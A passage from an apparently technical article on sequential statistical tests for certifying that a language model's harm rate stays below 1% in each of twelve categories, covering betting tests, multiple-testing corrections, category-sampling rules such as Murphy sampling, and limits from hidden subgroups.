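An evaluator who can plan the looks in advance can also use a group-sequential design, which is common in clinical trials. It fixes a small number of looks and divides the error level among them. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design applies the same significance level at each look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design requires very strong evidence at early looks, which leaves nearly the full error level for the last one.

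Both designs were made for data that roughly follow a normal distribution. Counts as small as one or two harmful responses don't, so the versions below use exact probabilities and keep only the idea behind each design. The Pocock version certifies after 365 responses if none was harmful, after 553 if at most one was, and after 717 if at most two were. Each look alone has a false certification rate of about 2.5%, and the three together have a rate just under 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming version certifies after 430 responses if none was harmful and after 641 if at most two were. A look a third of the way through would be pointless, because even zero harmful responses by then would not be enough to certify.

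| Test | Most responses | Average at 0.1% | Chance of certifying at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 628 | 628 | 97% |
| Pocock version | 717 | 438 | 97% |
| O'Brien–Fleming version | 641 | 504 | 97% |
| Fixed bet at 0.1% | no limit | 445 | 100% eventually |
| Plug-in starting at 0.1% | no limit | 457 | 100% eventually |

Checking after every response adds very little to the average number of responses needed to certify a very safe category. It matters more when the number of responses is capped. After 717 responses, the fixed bet has certified a category with a harm rate of 0.1% about 90% of the time, compared with 97% for the Pocock version. This is because the betting tests reserve part of their error allowance for later certificates, and an evaluator who has to stop at 717 leaves that part unused. For intervals, Howard and colleagues report that staying valid at every look less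 than doubles the usual width, over sample sizes that span five orders of magnitude.

A group-sequential design is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who runs prompts in batches and is certain to stop at a given number. But it depends on keeping to that plan. If an evaluator using the Pocock version takes one extra look after 299 responses, and certifies the category when all of them are harmless, the chance of false certification rises from 5% to 7%. An evaluator who reaches 717 responses with three harmful ones can't get a valid certificate by testing further, because the design has used up its error allowance. With a betting test, the evaluator can keep the current wealth and send another prompt.

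## How do results from several categories become one verdict?

With twelve categories, the evaluator plays twelve betting games, one per category, each against the hypothesis that the category's harm rate is at least 1%. How to combine the results depends on the verdict. To issue the certificate, the evaluator must reject the union null, the hypothesis that at least one category is at or above the threshold, while declaring the model unsafe requires rejecting the intersection null, the hypothesis that every category is at or below it. Running twelve tests raises the risk of wrongly declaring the model unsafe, but not the risk of wrongly issuing the certificate.

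### Certifying at the full 5%

The evaluator can test each category at the full 5% level, however many there are, because the certificate is issued only if every category passes. Someone who runs twelve tests usually has to make each one stricter, since the chances of error add up. But suppose the harm rate for fraud is 1% or more. A false certificate then requires the fraud test to err, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other eleven tests can only prevent the certificate. The same argument works for any bad category.

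Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger proposed it in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (a 1980 report, published as a journal article in 1982) for products that must meet several standards at once. His example was upholstery fabric, which had nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. He noted that a realistic joint model of all nine measurements would be very hard to build, while testing each one alone is easy. The proof doesn't need a joint model, so it also holds if results in different categories are correlated.

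The evaluator can't relax the individual tests even though a model has to pass all twelve, so each category still needs a boundary of 20. Berger proved that, under mild conditions, the error probability of the combined test can get arbitrarily close to the full 5%. The worst case is a model with one category exactly at the threshold and all the others so safe that they are almost sure to pass, and the evaluator can't rule this case out. If every category instead had a harm rate of exactly 1% and the results were independent, the chance of a false certificate would be 0.05^12, which is practically zero.

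The same reasoning works for e-processes. Let *E*₁, …, *E*₁₂ be the wealth in the twelve games. If category *j* is bad, the smallest of the twelve is never larger than *E*ⱼ, so at any stopping time

expected value of min(*E*₁, …, *E*₁₂) ≤ expected value of *E*ⱼ ≤ 1.

The minimum is therefore an e-process for the union null, and the evaluator can issue the certificate when it reaches 20.

The twelve games can reach 20 at different times. Once a category's wealth reaches 20, the evaluator can close the category and stop betting on it, so its wealth stays fixed. The evaluator can certify the model when the last category closes. By Ville's inequality, a bad category still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

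The evaluator can also use all the results so far to choose which category to sample next. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, proves that each category's test stays valid if the choice comes before the response it applies to and the category's mean doesn't depend on earlier observations. A category's wealth doesn't change while the evaluator samples the others.

### The cost of needing every test to pass

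As with tests of fixed size, this rule can fail to certify a model that is below the threshold in every category. If all twelve categories have a harm rate of 0.1% and the results are independent, Wald's test with boundaries of 20 and 0.05 passes each category about 98% of the time, but all twelve only about 76% of the time. Limiting the number of prompts can lower these chances further. With at most 717 responses per category and no lower boundary, the chance of passing is about 90% for one category and 29% for all twelve.

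The evaluator can make up for this by requiring stronger evidence before giving up on a category. With a lower boundary of 0.05/12, or 1/240, the chance of wrongly giving up on a category with a harm rate of 0.1% is at most 0.42%, so the chance of doing so in any of the twelve is at most 5%. The evaluator therefore corrects for the number of categories when limiting missed certifications, instead of false ones. This correction makes bad categories slower to reject. At a harm rate of 5%, the test now usually ends at the third harmful response, after about 60 prompts on average instead of 40.

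A cleverer way of combining the results is unlikely to help much. Berger cites a theorem by Erich Lehmann that, under certain conditions, the intersection-union test is the most powerful monotone test. A test is monotone if, whenever it certifies one model, it also certifies any model whose results are at least as good in every category. More powerful tests exist in some settings. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs one for normally distributed data that is always more powerful than the standard likelihood ratio test at the same error level. But where Lehmann's theorem applies, a test that is more powerful everywhere cannot be monotone. It would sometimes certify one model and refuse another with equal or better results in every category, which a safety evaluator would struggle to defend.

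*Betting on Bets* (2026) tests whether one distribution dominates another at every point of a finite set. It notes that taking the minimum of the e-processes can be very conservative, because the minimum ignores dependence between the individual hypotheses. But it also proves that the minimum achieves the best possible long-run growth rate in this setting if the individual bets are optimal.

In the harm example, results from other categories can't help certify the fraud category. The evaluator must rule out the possibility that fraud alone has a 1% harm rate while the other categories are as safe as they look, and only responses to fraud prompts bear on that. Using evidence from other categories would require assuming that harm rates are related across categories, and the purpose of testing every category is to avoid relying on such an assumption.

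### Declaring the model unsafe

To show that the model is unsafe, the evaluator bets on harmful responses instead. A bet on a harm rate of 5% multiplies the wealth by 5 after a harmful response and by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, after a harmless one. If the true rate is 1% or less, this bet doesn't make money on average.

If every category is exactly at 1%, an evaluator who declares the model unsafe as soon as any category's wealth reaches 20 will be wrong if any one of the twelve tests gives a wrong result. If each test has a 5% chance of error and the results are independent, the probability of a wrong verdict is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

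The simplest remedy is to split the error level equally among the twelve categories. Each gets 5%/12, so its boundary rises from 20 to 240. The chance that any category wrongly reaches 240 is at most 12/240, or 5%. For a category with a 5% harm rate, the minimum average number of responses rises from about 73 to about 133.

Averaging the wealth of the twelve categories is never worse than splitting. The average reaches 20 when the total reaches 240, which happens no later than when one category reaches 240. If four categories have a wealth of 60 each and the rest have almost none, the average is already 20, although no category is close to 240. Cho, Gan and Kallus (2024) use averaging for this reason in their tests on several data streams in *Peeking with PEAK*, and prove that it is strictly better than splitting. An average of e-values also stays valid under any dependence. *E-values* (2019)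 shows that, if nothing is known about the dependence, essentially no other rule that treats all e-values alike can do better.

Multiplying the amounts of wealth can be much faster, but it needs stronger assumptions. According to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), the product is valid if the e-values are independent or if each is valid given the earlier results. Multiplication works best if every category is bad. When all twelve have a harm rate of 5% and the evaluator sends one prompt to each per round, the product reaches 20 in about six rounds. If only one category is at 5% and the rest are at 0.1%, the product typically shrinks by about a third per round, because the losses in eleven categories outweigh the gains in one.

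Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, describe averaging the evidence as suited to cases where one hypothesis is false, and multiplying it to cases where all are. They propose multiplying the evidence within every possible group of categories, then taking a weighted sum of the products. In the long run, this sum grows as fast as the product for the group of bad categories, whatever its size.

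Another solution is to keep a single pot of money and choose which category to bet on before each response. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, show that the resulting product is a valid test at the ordinary boundary of 20. Under the intersection null, every available bet is fair or unfavourable, so no way of choosing among them makes money on average. The evaluator can therefore concentrate on the category that looks worst without raising the boundary to account for the twelve categories. Sandoval and colleagues also give a rule for choosing categories that makes the pot grow, in the long run, as fast as if the evaluator had known from the start where the strongest evidence was, although some prompts are used in finding it.

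When the single pot reaches a wealth of 20, the evaluator can conclude only that at least one category is unsafe. The 20 might come from a fivefold gain on fraud and a fourfold gain on weapons, neither of which would be convincing alone. To name an unsafe category, the evaluator needs that category's own wealth to reach something like the boundary of 240.

The evaluator can use the same responses to test for both the certificate and the unsafe verdict, each at a 5% error level. If the worst category's true harm rate is below 1%, only the unsafe verdict can be wrong, and if it is above 1%, only the certificate can be wrong. The total chance of a wrong verdict is therefore at most 5%, unless the rate is exactly 1%, in which case it is at most 10%.

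### Publishing a list of passes

Often only some categories pass, and the evaluator may want to publish a list of them. This makes a separate claim about each category listed, so a single wrong entry makes the list wrong. If six categories are exactly at the threshold, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 26% chance that at least one will be listed wrongly. The certificate remains valid because it requires all six to pass.

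One remedy is family-wise error control, which limits the probability that the list contains any wrong pass. A boundary of 240 for every category achieves this, but it is stricter than necessary. Dubey and Huo use a method called closed testing. To pass fraud, the evaluator must reject the hypothesis that fraud is bad, and also every hypothesis that fraud is bad together with some group of other categories. If the evaluator tests each of these hypotheses with the average wealth of the categories in it, the method reduces to a simple rule:

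a category passes if its wealth exceeds 20 by at least the combined shortfall of all categories below 20.

Suppose one category has lost almost all its wealth, leaving it about 20 short. Each of the others then needs a wealth of about 40 to pass. If every category reaches 20, they all pass and the model is certified. The rule is valid because a category can pass wrongly only if the average wealth of the categories that are not actually below the harm threshold reaches 20, and the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%.

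The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries on the list. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure called e-BH. For twelve categories and a 5% rate, e-BH finds the largest *k* for which *k* categories each have wealth of at least 240/*k*, and passes those categories. The guarantee holds at any stopping time, even if the evaluator chooses categories adaptively. Lin and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator samples only categories that haven't passed, later results never remove a category from the list.

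The table shows how much wealth each passing category needs if the failing ones have almost none. The numbers in brackets are how many responses are needed at the 90% stake if none of them is harmful.

| Failing categories | Any wrong pass at most 5% likely | Expected share of wrong passes at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (332) | 20 (332) |
| 1 | 40 (408) | 21.8 (341) |
| 3 | 80 (485) | 26.7 (363) |
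| 6 | 140 (547) | 40 (408) |
| 11 | 240 (606) | 240 (606) |

Controlling the false discovery rate takes less evidence because it tolerates some wrong passes. Suppose again that six categories are exactly at 1%, while the other six are very safe and have passed. A category at 1% can now pass with a wealth of 240/7, or about 34, and each of the six has about a 2.9% chance of reaching it. The chance of at least one wrong pass is therefore about 16%, even though the expected share of wrong passes among all passes is well below 5%.

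For twelve categories, family-wise control is the better choice. Someone who consults the list about self-harm relies on that one entry, so a low average error across the list does little to help them if that entry is wrong. Family-wise control also needs only 67 more clean responses per category if one category fails. Some safety researchers already use family-wise corrections. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), which gives six models the same 600 prompts, compares them using Holm's method, a family-wise correction for tests of fixed size.

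False-discovery control makes more sense for a long list used to direct further work. If half of 112 combinations of policy area and language failed, family-wise control would require 778 clean responses from each of the other 56, while false-discovery control would require 408.

An evaluator who closes each category when its wealth reaches 20 will have too little wealth to certify a partial list if one category later fails. The evaluator can then reopen the closed categories and resume betting from their current wealth without invalidating the test.

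### Testing the average instead

A pooled test needs fewer prompts because it makes a claim only about the weighted average of the categories' harm rates. The evaluator draws each prompt's category at random according to the weights and plays one game with all the responses. If every category has a harm rate of 0.1%, the test takes an average of about 445 prompts in total, about as many as the certificate requires for each category.

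A pooled test saves prompts because it checks only whether the average harm rate is below the threshold, which is easier to show. It can therefore pass a model with a bad category, such as the earlier example with eleven categories at 0.1% and one at 5%. A test that bets on an average of 0.5% is sure to pass that model eventually, after about 2,000 prompts on average. By then the evaluator will have seen about eight harmful responses in the bad category alone.

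Hait measured how much pooling can reduce the number of comparisons needed by replaying published results from two language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. The aim was to show that one model was more accurate than the other, so the data are differences in accuracy, not harm rates. With subjects weighted equally, the pooled method needed a median of 305 paired comparisons. A stratified method, which kept a separate confidence sequence for each subject and combined them into a bound on the average, needed 30,385.

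That hundredfold difference overstates the penalty for stratifying. Hait describes the stratified method as intentionally conservative when only the average matters, and notes that sharper stratified methods exist. In a simplified case with identical categories, he finds that the penalty for keeping separate intervals grows roughly in proportion to their number.

Another experiment is closer to the choice between a certificate and a full report. Hait defined three averages that weighted the subjects differently. Showing that the better model was ahead on one of them took a median of 185 to 205 comparisons. Showing that it was ahead on all three took 285, using Berger's rule, which does not split the error level. Reporting a separate interval for each average, with the error level split three ways, took 445, though part of the increase came from giving these intervals both lower and upper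 limits.

The better model was ahead in all 57 subjects, but in one of them by only 0.29 percentage points. By the usual normal approximation, confirming that lead at the 5% level would take at least 40,000 comparisons in that subject alone. The figures above don't measure how many comparisons it would take to confirm a lead in every subject.

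## Which category should be sampled next, and how many prompts does a verdict take?

The evaluator may use the results so far to pick the next category without affecting the error level, but the choice can change how many prompts a verdict takes. In *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) study how to test whether the lowest of several averages lies above or below a threshold. If the averages are safe-response rates and the threshold is 99%, "above" corresponds to the certificate and "below" to the verdict that the model is unsafe. The test must reach one of these verdicts and be wrong at most 5% of the time. They calculate the minimum average number of prompts any such test needs, and how an ideal test would divide them among the categories.

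### The smallest possible number of prompts

The calculation uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data distinguish two probability distributions. For a true harm rate *p* and a threshold γ it is

d(*p*, γ) = *p* ln(*p*/γ) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − γ)).

This is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one response gives against a harm rate of γ when the true rate is *p*. For a true rate of 0.1% and a threshold of 1% it is 0.00674, the same as the average step of Wald's test when the evaluator has guessed the rate correctly. Applied to the error level δ instead of harm rates, the same formula gives the total evidence a verdict requires:

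kl(δ, 1 − δ) = δ ln(δ/(1 − δ)) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ),

which is about 2.65 when δ is 5%. The bounds on the average number of prompts are then

certificate: at least kl(δ, 1 − δ) × the sum of 1/d(*p*, γ) over all categories;

unsafe verdict: at least kl(δ, 1 − δ) × 1/d(*p*, γ) for the worst category alone.

The first bound comes from comparing two models that differ only in their harm rate for fraud, which is 0.1% in the first and 1% in the second. All other categories are below the threshold. The test has to certify the first model at least 95% of the time and the second at most 5% of the time. Only responses to fraud prompts can tell the two apart, and when the first model is being tested, each response adds 0.00674 on average to the log-likelihood ratio between them. The expected total must reach at least 2.65 to meet both requirements, so the test needs at least 2.65/0.00674, or about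 393, fraud prompts on average. The same argument gives a minimum for every category, and the sum of these minimums is a lower bound on the total number of prompts.

To reach an unsafe verdict, the evaluator only has to rule out models in which every category is safe. If fraud has a harm rate of 3% and the other eleven categories are safe, the closest all-safe model differs only in its fraud rate, so responses from the other categories don't help rule it out. If several categories are unsafe, each provides evidence, but the worst provides the most per prompt, so the bound assumes that every prompt goes to that category.

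| Harm rate | d(*p*, 1%) | Fewest prompts on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00674 | 393 |
| 0.3% | 0.00341 | 776 |
| 0.5% | 0.00155 | 1,713 |
| 0.9% | 0.00005 | 50,700 |
| 2% | 0.00391 | 677 |
| 3% | 0.01316 | 201 |
| 5% | 0.04129 | 64 |

Suppose eleven categories have a harm rate of 0.1% and the twelfth has a rate of 0.5%. Certifying this model takes at least 11 × 393 + 1,713, or about 6,040, prompts on average. The category at 0.5% uses 28% of them, and each of the others uses 6.5%. If the twelfth category were at 0.9%, the total would rise to about 55,000, and that category would use 92% of them. By contrast, showing that a model has a category above the threshold takes at least 201 prompts when that category is at 3%, however many other categories there are.

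At a rate of exactly 1%, the divergence is zero, so the bound is infinite. Kaufmann and colleagues also prove that if every category is exactly at the threshold, a test with a 5% error level has at most a 10% chance of ever stopping.

The betting tests from the earlier sections come fairly close to 6,040 prompts. They are a little slower partly because they never call a safe model unsafe and are sure to certify it eventually. This raises the evidence needed from 2.65 to ln 20, or about 3.00, and the minimum to about 6,830 prompts. The evaluator also doesn't know which category has which rate, so the same bet is used in every category, with half the money on 0.1% and half on 0.5%. This bet takes 503 prompts on average at 0.1% and at most about 2,390 at 0.5%. The total is then at most about 7,900 prompts, 31% above the bound of 6,040.

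### Certifying and exposing call for opposite sampling

An ideal test sends prompts to every category if the model is safe, and almost all of its prompts to the worst category if the model is unsafe. But the evaluator doesn't know beforehand whether the model is safe.

For the certificate, however, the evaluator hardly needs a sampling rule. If the evaluator closes each category's betting game at a wealth of 20, the total number of prompts is the sum of the prompts each of the twelve categories needs, whether the evaluator finishes one category before starting the next or rotates through them all. A category near the threshold gets more prompts because its game stays open longer.

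The order of testing matters if one category exceeds the harm threshold. An evaluator who tests the eleven safe categories first will use about 4,900 prompts before reaching the one that rules out the certificate. So the evaluator should start with the categories that look most suspicious, and must decide how quickly to follow up a suspicion and when to drop it.

The best division also depends on what the evaluator wants to report. Hait gives allocation formulas for estimating an average over categories. In the example, with equal weights, an evaluator who wants the most precise estimate of the average harm rate would put about 17% of the prompts in the category at 0.5%. One who builds an interval for the average from separate intervals for each category would put about 13% there. Both shares are well below the 28% that the certificate requires, because Hait's formulas depend on how variable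 the responses are and not on how far each rate is from 1%.

### Three rules for choosing the next category

The simplest of the three rules that Kaufmann and colleagues compare uses confidence bounds. Applied to harm rates, the rule has the evaluator compute an upper confidence limit for each category and draw the next prompt from the category with the highest limit. That category is the furthest from meeting the requirement for a certificate, which is that every limit falls below 1%. For normally distributed data, they prove that this rule reaches the lower bound for certifying as the error level goes to zero.

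The rule is wasteful if the model is unsafe. Its upper limits are high for bad categories, but also for categories with few responses, so the evaluator keeps returning to safe ones. Kaufmann and colleagues give a formula for the waste when exactly one category is bad. Suppose the other eleven are as far below the threshold as the bad one is above it. With normally distributed data and a very small error level, each safe category then gets at least a ninth as many observations as the bad one. Together the eleven take more than half of all observations, and the test is at least 2.2 times as long as the ideal one.

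In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the evaluator keeps a probability distribution for each category's harm rate and updates it with each response. Before each prompt, the evaluator draws one possible rate for every category from these distributions and picks the category with the highest draw. In the long run, almost all prompts go to the category with the highest true rate. This is ideal for exposing a bad category, and Kaufmann and colleagues show that the method reaches the lower bound for this task if a single category is worst. The method is badly suited to certification because it concentrates on the worst category even when that category is safe. In the example above, the category at 0.5% would eventually get nearly all the prompts, although it needs only 28%.

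Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose Murphy sampling, named after Murphy's law, which always assumes that at least one category is bad, even when the data suggest otherwise. The evaluator draws a set of twelve rates, as in Thompson sampling, and redraws the whole set until at least one rate is 1% or higher. The next prompt goes to the category with the highest rate in that set.

Suppose, for example, that one category has produced 300 responses and another 100, all harmless, and that all rates were equally plausible at the start. Confidence-bound sampling would always choose the category with 100 responses next. Thompson sampling would choose it 75% of the time, and Murphy sampling 91% of the time. Murphy sampling chooses it more often than Thompson sampling because it conditions on some category having a rate of at least 1%, and a rate that high is still plausible in the category with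 fewer responses.

Murphy sampling produces the right shares whether the model is safe or unsafe. If the model is safe, the probability that a category is bad, given *n* responses to its prompts, shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−*n* d(*p*, γ)). Murphy sampling tends to sample the category where this probability is largest, so it keeps *n* × d(*p*, γ) about equal across categories. This makes *n* proportional to 1/d(*p*, γ), as in the lower bound. If the model is unsafe, the data soon make it almost certain that some category is bad. The evaluator then discards hardly any draws, and the method behaves like Thompson sampling.

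Redrawing takes little computing time at the error level used here. Even when each of the twelve categories has 332 harmless responses and no harmful ones, about 35% of the drawn sets contain a rate of at least 1%. Redrawing would take longer at much stricter error levels.

| Sampling rule | Certifying a safe model | Exposing an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound | reaches the lower bound | keeps sampling safe categories |
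| Thompson | concentrates on one category | reaches the lower bound |
| Murphy | reaches the lower bound | reaches the lower bound |

All the entries in the table describe what happens as the error level goes to zero. For Murphy sampling, Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the shares converge to the ideal ones with probability 1, and that the number of prompts divided by ln(1/δ) ends up no larger than in the ideal test. The proof requires the evaluator to rule out in advance harm rates arbitrarily close to 0% and 100%, which the two-category example doesn't do. The result also applies to individual runs, not to the average over runs. Jourdan and Réda (2023), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, point out that no one has proved an upper bound on the average number of prompts Murphy sampling takes. Rare but very long runs could make that average much larger than the typical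 run.

### Separate and aggregated stopping rules

Kaufmann and colleagues consider three stopping rules, each valid with any of the sampling rules. All three require each category to pass separately for a certificate, so they differ mainly in how they reach an unsafe verdict.

The separate rule, which the paper calls Box, looks at one category at a time. The evaluator certifies the model when every category has an observed harm rate *p̂* below the threshold and

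*n* d(*p̂*, γ) ≥ 3 ln(1 + ln *n*) + *T*(ln(1/δ)).

Here *n* is the number of responses in the category and *T* is a function the paper defines. The first term on the right corrects for checking the result after every response. The evaluator declares the model unsafe when any one category passes a similar test on the other side of the threshold, which uses δ divided by the number of categories.

The aggregated rule can also reach an unsafe verdict by pooling responses from several categories. If no category's harm rate is above 1%, the expected harm rate in any pool is also at most 1%, however the evaluator divided the prompts among the categories. So a pool with too many harmful responses shows that at least one of its categories is above 1%, but not which one. The evaluator may test every possible pool, but must divide δ among them. Kaufmann and colleagues divide δ equally among the pool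 sizes, then divide each share equally among the pools of that size.

Suppose all twelve categories have an observed harm rate of 5% and equal numbers of responses. Under the separate rule, the evaluator can stop when any one category has about 512 responses. Under the aggregated rule, the evaluator can stop when all twelve together have about 512, or 43 each. If only four categories are at 5%, those four together need about 700 responses, or 175 each, but an evaluator who sampled only one of the four from the start would have needed only 512. Pooling helps when the evaluator has already spread the prompts over several bad categories.

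The third rule, a generalized likelihood ratio test, adds up the evidence from every category whose observed rate is above the threshold, which resembles multiplying the categories' wealth in the betting games. A weaker result in one category then doesn't dilute a strong result in another, but the sum has to reach a much higher boundary than under the aggregated rule. With twelve categories and a 5% error level, the main term of the boundary is about 82, compared with 15 to 24 for the aggregated rule, depending on the size of the pool.

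These boundaries are too strict to be useful for certifying a model at a 1% threshold. When no responses are harmful, the separate rule requires about 1,810 responses per category, whereas the fixed bet on 0.1% requires 332 and the plug-in bet 323. The evaluator can avoid the extra responses by combining Murphy sampling with the betting tests.

### What the simulations found

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the rules with a threshold of zero on simulated data from normal distributions with a variance of 1. In this literature, each source of data is called an arm, after the lever of a slot machine. In their setup, an arm with an average below zero corresponds to a bad category.

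The first experiment used 5,000 runs and ten arms with averages evenly spaced from −1 to 1, so half the arms were bad. Murphy sampling stopped sooner than confidence-bound sampling under all three stopping rules. With either sampling rule, the aggregated stopping rule was fastest on average, followed by the separate rule and then the likelihood ratio test. The experiment left out Thompson sampling because it behaves almost exactly like Murphy sampling when some arm is bad.

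The second experiment was run 500 times on five safe arms with averages from 0.5 to 1. Murphy and confidence-bound sampling took about equally long. Thompson sampling took far longer because it drew mostly from the arm closest to the threshold.

Another experiment used 100 arms and an error level of 10%. The bad arms had an average of −1 and the rest were exactly at the threshold. The aggregated rule always stopped sooner than the separate rule, and it also stopped sooner than the likelihood ratio test when fewer than about 70 arms were bad. When the bad arms had different averages, spread between −1 and 0, the likelihood ratio test never stopped sooner than the aggregated rule. The aggregated rule therefore looks better than the likelihood ratio test for a model with one or two bad categories out of twelve.

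No run in the first two experiments ended in a wrong verdict, and Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that their boundaries are still quite conservative. The lack of errors is weak evidence for this, because the worst arm was at −1 in one experiment and the closest safe arm was at 0.5 in the other. A test with a perfectly calibrated boundary reaches its 5% error rate when an arm is at the threshold, and makes far fewer errors when the arms are this far away. The comparison of 1,810 clean responses with 332 is more direct evidence that the boundaries are conservative.

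None of these data came from language models, and harmful responses at a rate of 0.1% are far from normally distributed. The theory describes very small error levels, while the evaluator here uses 5%. Kaufmann and colleagues found that Murphy sampling had not reached its ideal shares even at the smallest error level they tried, and they call the behaviour at moderate error levels an open problem.

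Murphy sampling did less well in Jourdan and Réda's simulations. They used 100 normally distributed arms with averages of 0.5 or −0.5, an error level of 1% and 1,000 runs per setting, and varied the number of arms beyond the threshold from 5 to 95. Murphy sampling took longer than their own rule, APGAI, and the gap grew as more arms were beyond the threshold. Murphy sampling kept dividing its observations among these arms, although confirming that one of them was beyond the threshold would have been enough for a verdict.

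APGAI is also easier to run. If every observed harm rate is at or below the threshold, the evaluator samples the category with the least evidence of being safe. Otherwise, it samples the category with the most evidence of being unsafe. With a 1% threshold, a single harmful response among the first 99 in a category triggers the second rule. The evaluator then stays with that category until it has 100 responses, or longer if another harmful one appears. This doesn't increase the number of responses needed to certify a safe model, because each category needs several hundred anyway.

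Jourdan and Réda prove an upper bound on the average number of observations for APGAI, which Murphy sampling lacks. For normally distributed data, the bound matches the ideal test when no arm is beyond the threshold. When several are, the bound is looser, and in simulations APGAI sometimes took very long because it kept sampling a mildly bad arm when a much worse one was available. Forcing occasional exploration solved this. APGAI's stopping rule is unsuitable for low harm rates because, like Hoeffding's inequality, it allows for the largest possible variance. It would require about 65,000 clean responses in each of the twelve categories.

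### The cost of finding the bad category

The bound of 201 prompts for a category at 3% is too optimistic in practice because it assumes the evaluator already knows which category is bad and can send every prompt there. An evaluator who doesn't know has to start by cycling through all twelve, and the first harmful response from the bad category then arrives after just under 400 prompts on average, about twice the bound for the whole verdict. If three categories were at 3%, the first harmful response from any of them would take about 130 prompts.

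Kaufmann and colleagues prove that a test that treats all categories alike must sample each of them at least a certain number of times, even if only one is bad. The result matters in principle, but this minimum is tiny. With twelve categories and a 5% error level, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum at all. Even with an error level near zero, the minimum in this example is less than a twentieth of a prompt per category.

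Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, describe the search cost much more accurately. Their problem is to name one arm above a threshold or to conclude that there is none. If exactly one arm is above, the average number of observations is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

ln(1/δ)/Δ² + the sum over all arms of 1/(larger of two squared gaps).

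Δ is the distance of the bad arm from the threshold. The two gaps for each arm are its distance from the threshold and its distance from the bad arm. The first term is the number of prompts needed to confirm that the arm is bad. The second is the number needed to find it, which grows with the number of arms and doesn't depend on the error level. At a strict error level the first term dominates, which is why the asymptotic bound can omit the search. At an error level of 5%, ln(1/δ) is only about 3, and with twelve categories the search can take more prompts than the confirmation.

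*Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, nearly settled the case of one bad arm but left open the case of several. The new paper shows that the search takes fewer samples when there are several, because the evaluator can pick a random subset and expect it to contain a bad arm. With *m* equally bad arms out of *K*, a subset of about *K*/*m* arms is enough.

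Li and Cheung turn this into an algorithm that puts the arms in random order and alternates between separate tests on the first one, two, four, eight and so on. With twelve categories there would be five tests, and only the one that covers all twelve may conclude that no category is bad. A certificate would therefore take about five times as many prompts as that test alone. The lower bound holds only for error levels below one in a hundred million, and its constants are far from exact, so the result describes how the number of prompts the search needs will scale, but we can't use it to calculate that number for the example.

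Sandoval and colleagues bet a single pot of money on all categories, and next sample the category with the highest upper confidence limit on how fast the pot can grow. For yes-or-no data, the fastest possible growth per response is d(*p*, γ). They prove that as the error level δ goes to zero, the average number of prompts approaches ln(1/δ)/d(*p*, γ) for the category where the pot can grow fastest. In simulations, the pot eventually grew as fast under this rule as when they sampled only the best category. It grew very slowly when they sampled the categories evenly or at random.

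This can happen slowly. The confidence limits include an allowance for uncertainty that depends on the largest factor by which one response can multiply the wealth, and at a 1% threshold that factor can be 100. With the rule's exploration constant set to 1, the allowance is still about 3.9 after 1,000 responses in each of twelve categories, while the growth rate for a category with a 3% harm rate is only 0.013. The evaluator would in effect sample all categories evenly unless they set the constant very low.

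If the evaluator tests each category separately at the corrected boundary of 240, a category with a 3% harm rate needs at least 416 responses on average to reach it, so sampling all twelve categories equally until then takes about 5,000 prompts. A rule that samples suspicious categories more often avoids most of those prompts. APGAI and Murphy sampling both do this, and neither has any constants to set.

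An evaluator may also want to identify every bad category instead of stopping at the first. Lin and colleagues designed a sampling rule for this. For each category not yet identified, the evaluator computes the average growth of its log wealth per response, adds random noise that shrinks as responses accumulate, and samples the category with the highest result. In their simulations, this took fewer observations than sampling all categories equally or always choosing the category with the most wealth. The evaluator tends to identify the worst categories first, and those just above the threshold can take a very long time. Reaching a wealth of 240 takes at least about 5,000 prompts on average for a category at 1.5%, twelve times as many as for one at 3%.

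## What can be certified when the dangerous categories are not known in advance?

The certificate covers the average harm rate of each listed category, so it can miss a dangerous kind of prompt that is hidden inside a listed category or absent from the list. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which presents a method for finding where language models differ in performance, notes that it is often hard to know beforehand which groups of data matter, and that sorting by existing labels only helps if the right labels exist.

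Suppose 5% of the fraud prompts are about one particular scam, and the model responds harmfully to 10% of them. These prompts add 0.05 × 10% = 0.5 percentage points to the category's harm rate. If the other fraud prompts have a rate of 0.1%, the whole category is at about 0.6%, so certifying it as below 1% would be correct. A betting test that is sure to certify this category needs at least 3,100 responses on average. By then the evaluator will have seen about 18 harmful responses, about 15 of them about the same scam. The evaluator might discover the problem by reading these responses, but could not learn of it from the verdict alone.

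### What a low average implies

A certificate puts some limit on the harm rate of hidden subgroups. If a category's harm rate is below 1%, a subgroup that makes up a share *s* of its prompts must have a rate below 1%/*s*, because otherwise the subgroup alone would bring the category's rate to 1%. The limit is 20% for a subgroup with a 5% share, and there is no limit for a subgroup with a share below 1%.

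An evaluator can certify subgroups of a category without knowing what they are by testing the whole category against a lower threshold. If fewer than 0.05% of a category's responses are harmful, every subgroup with at least 5% of its prompts must have a rate below 1%, because a subgroup that size with a 1% rate would bring the whole category to at least 0.05%. Showing that a category is below 0.05% takes 5,990 responses with none harmful, or 71,880 for twelve categories.

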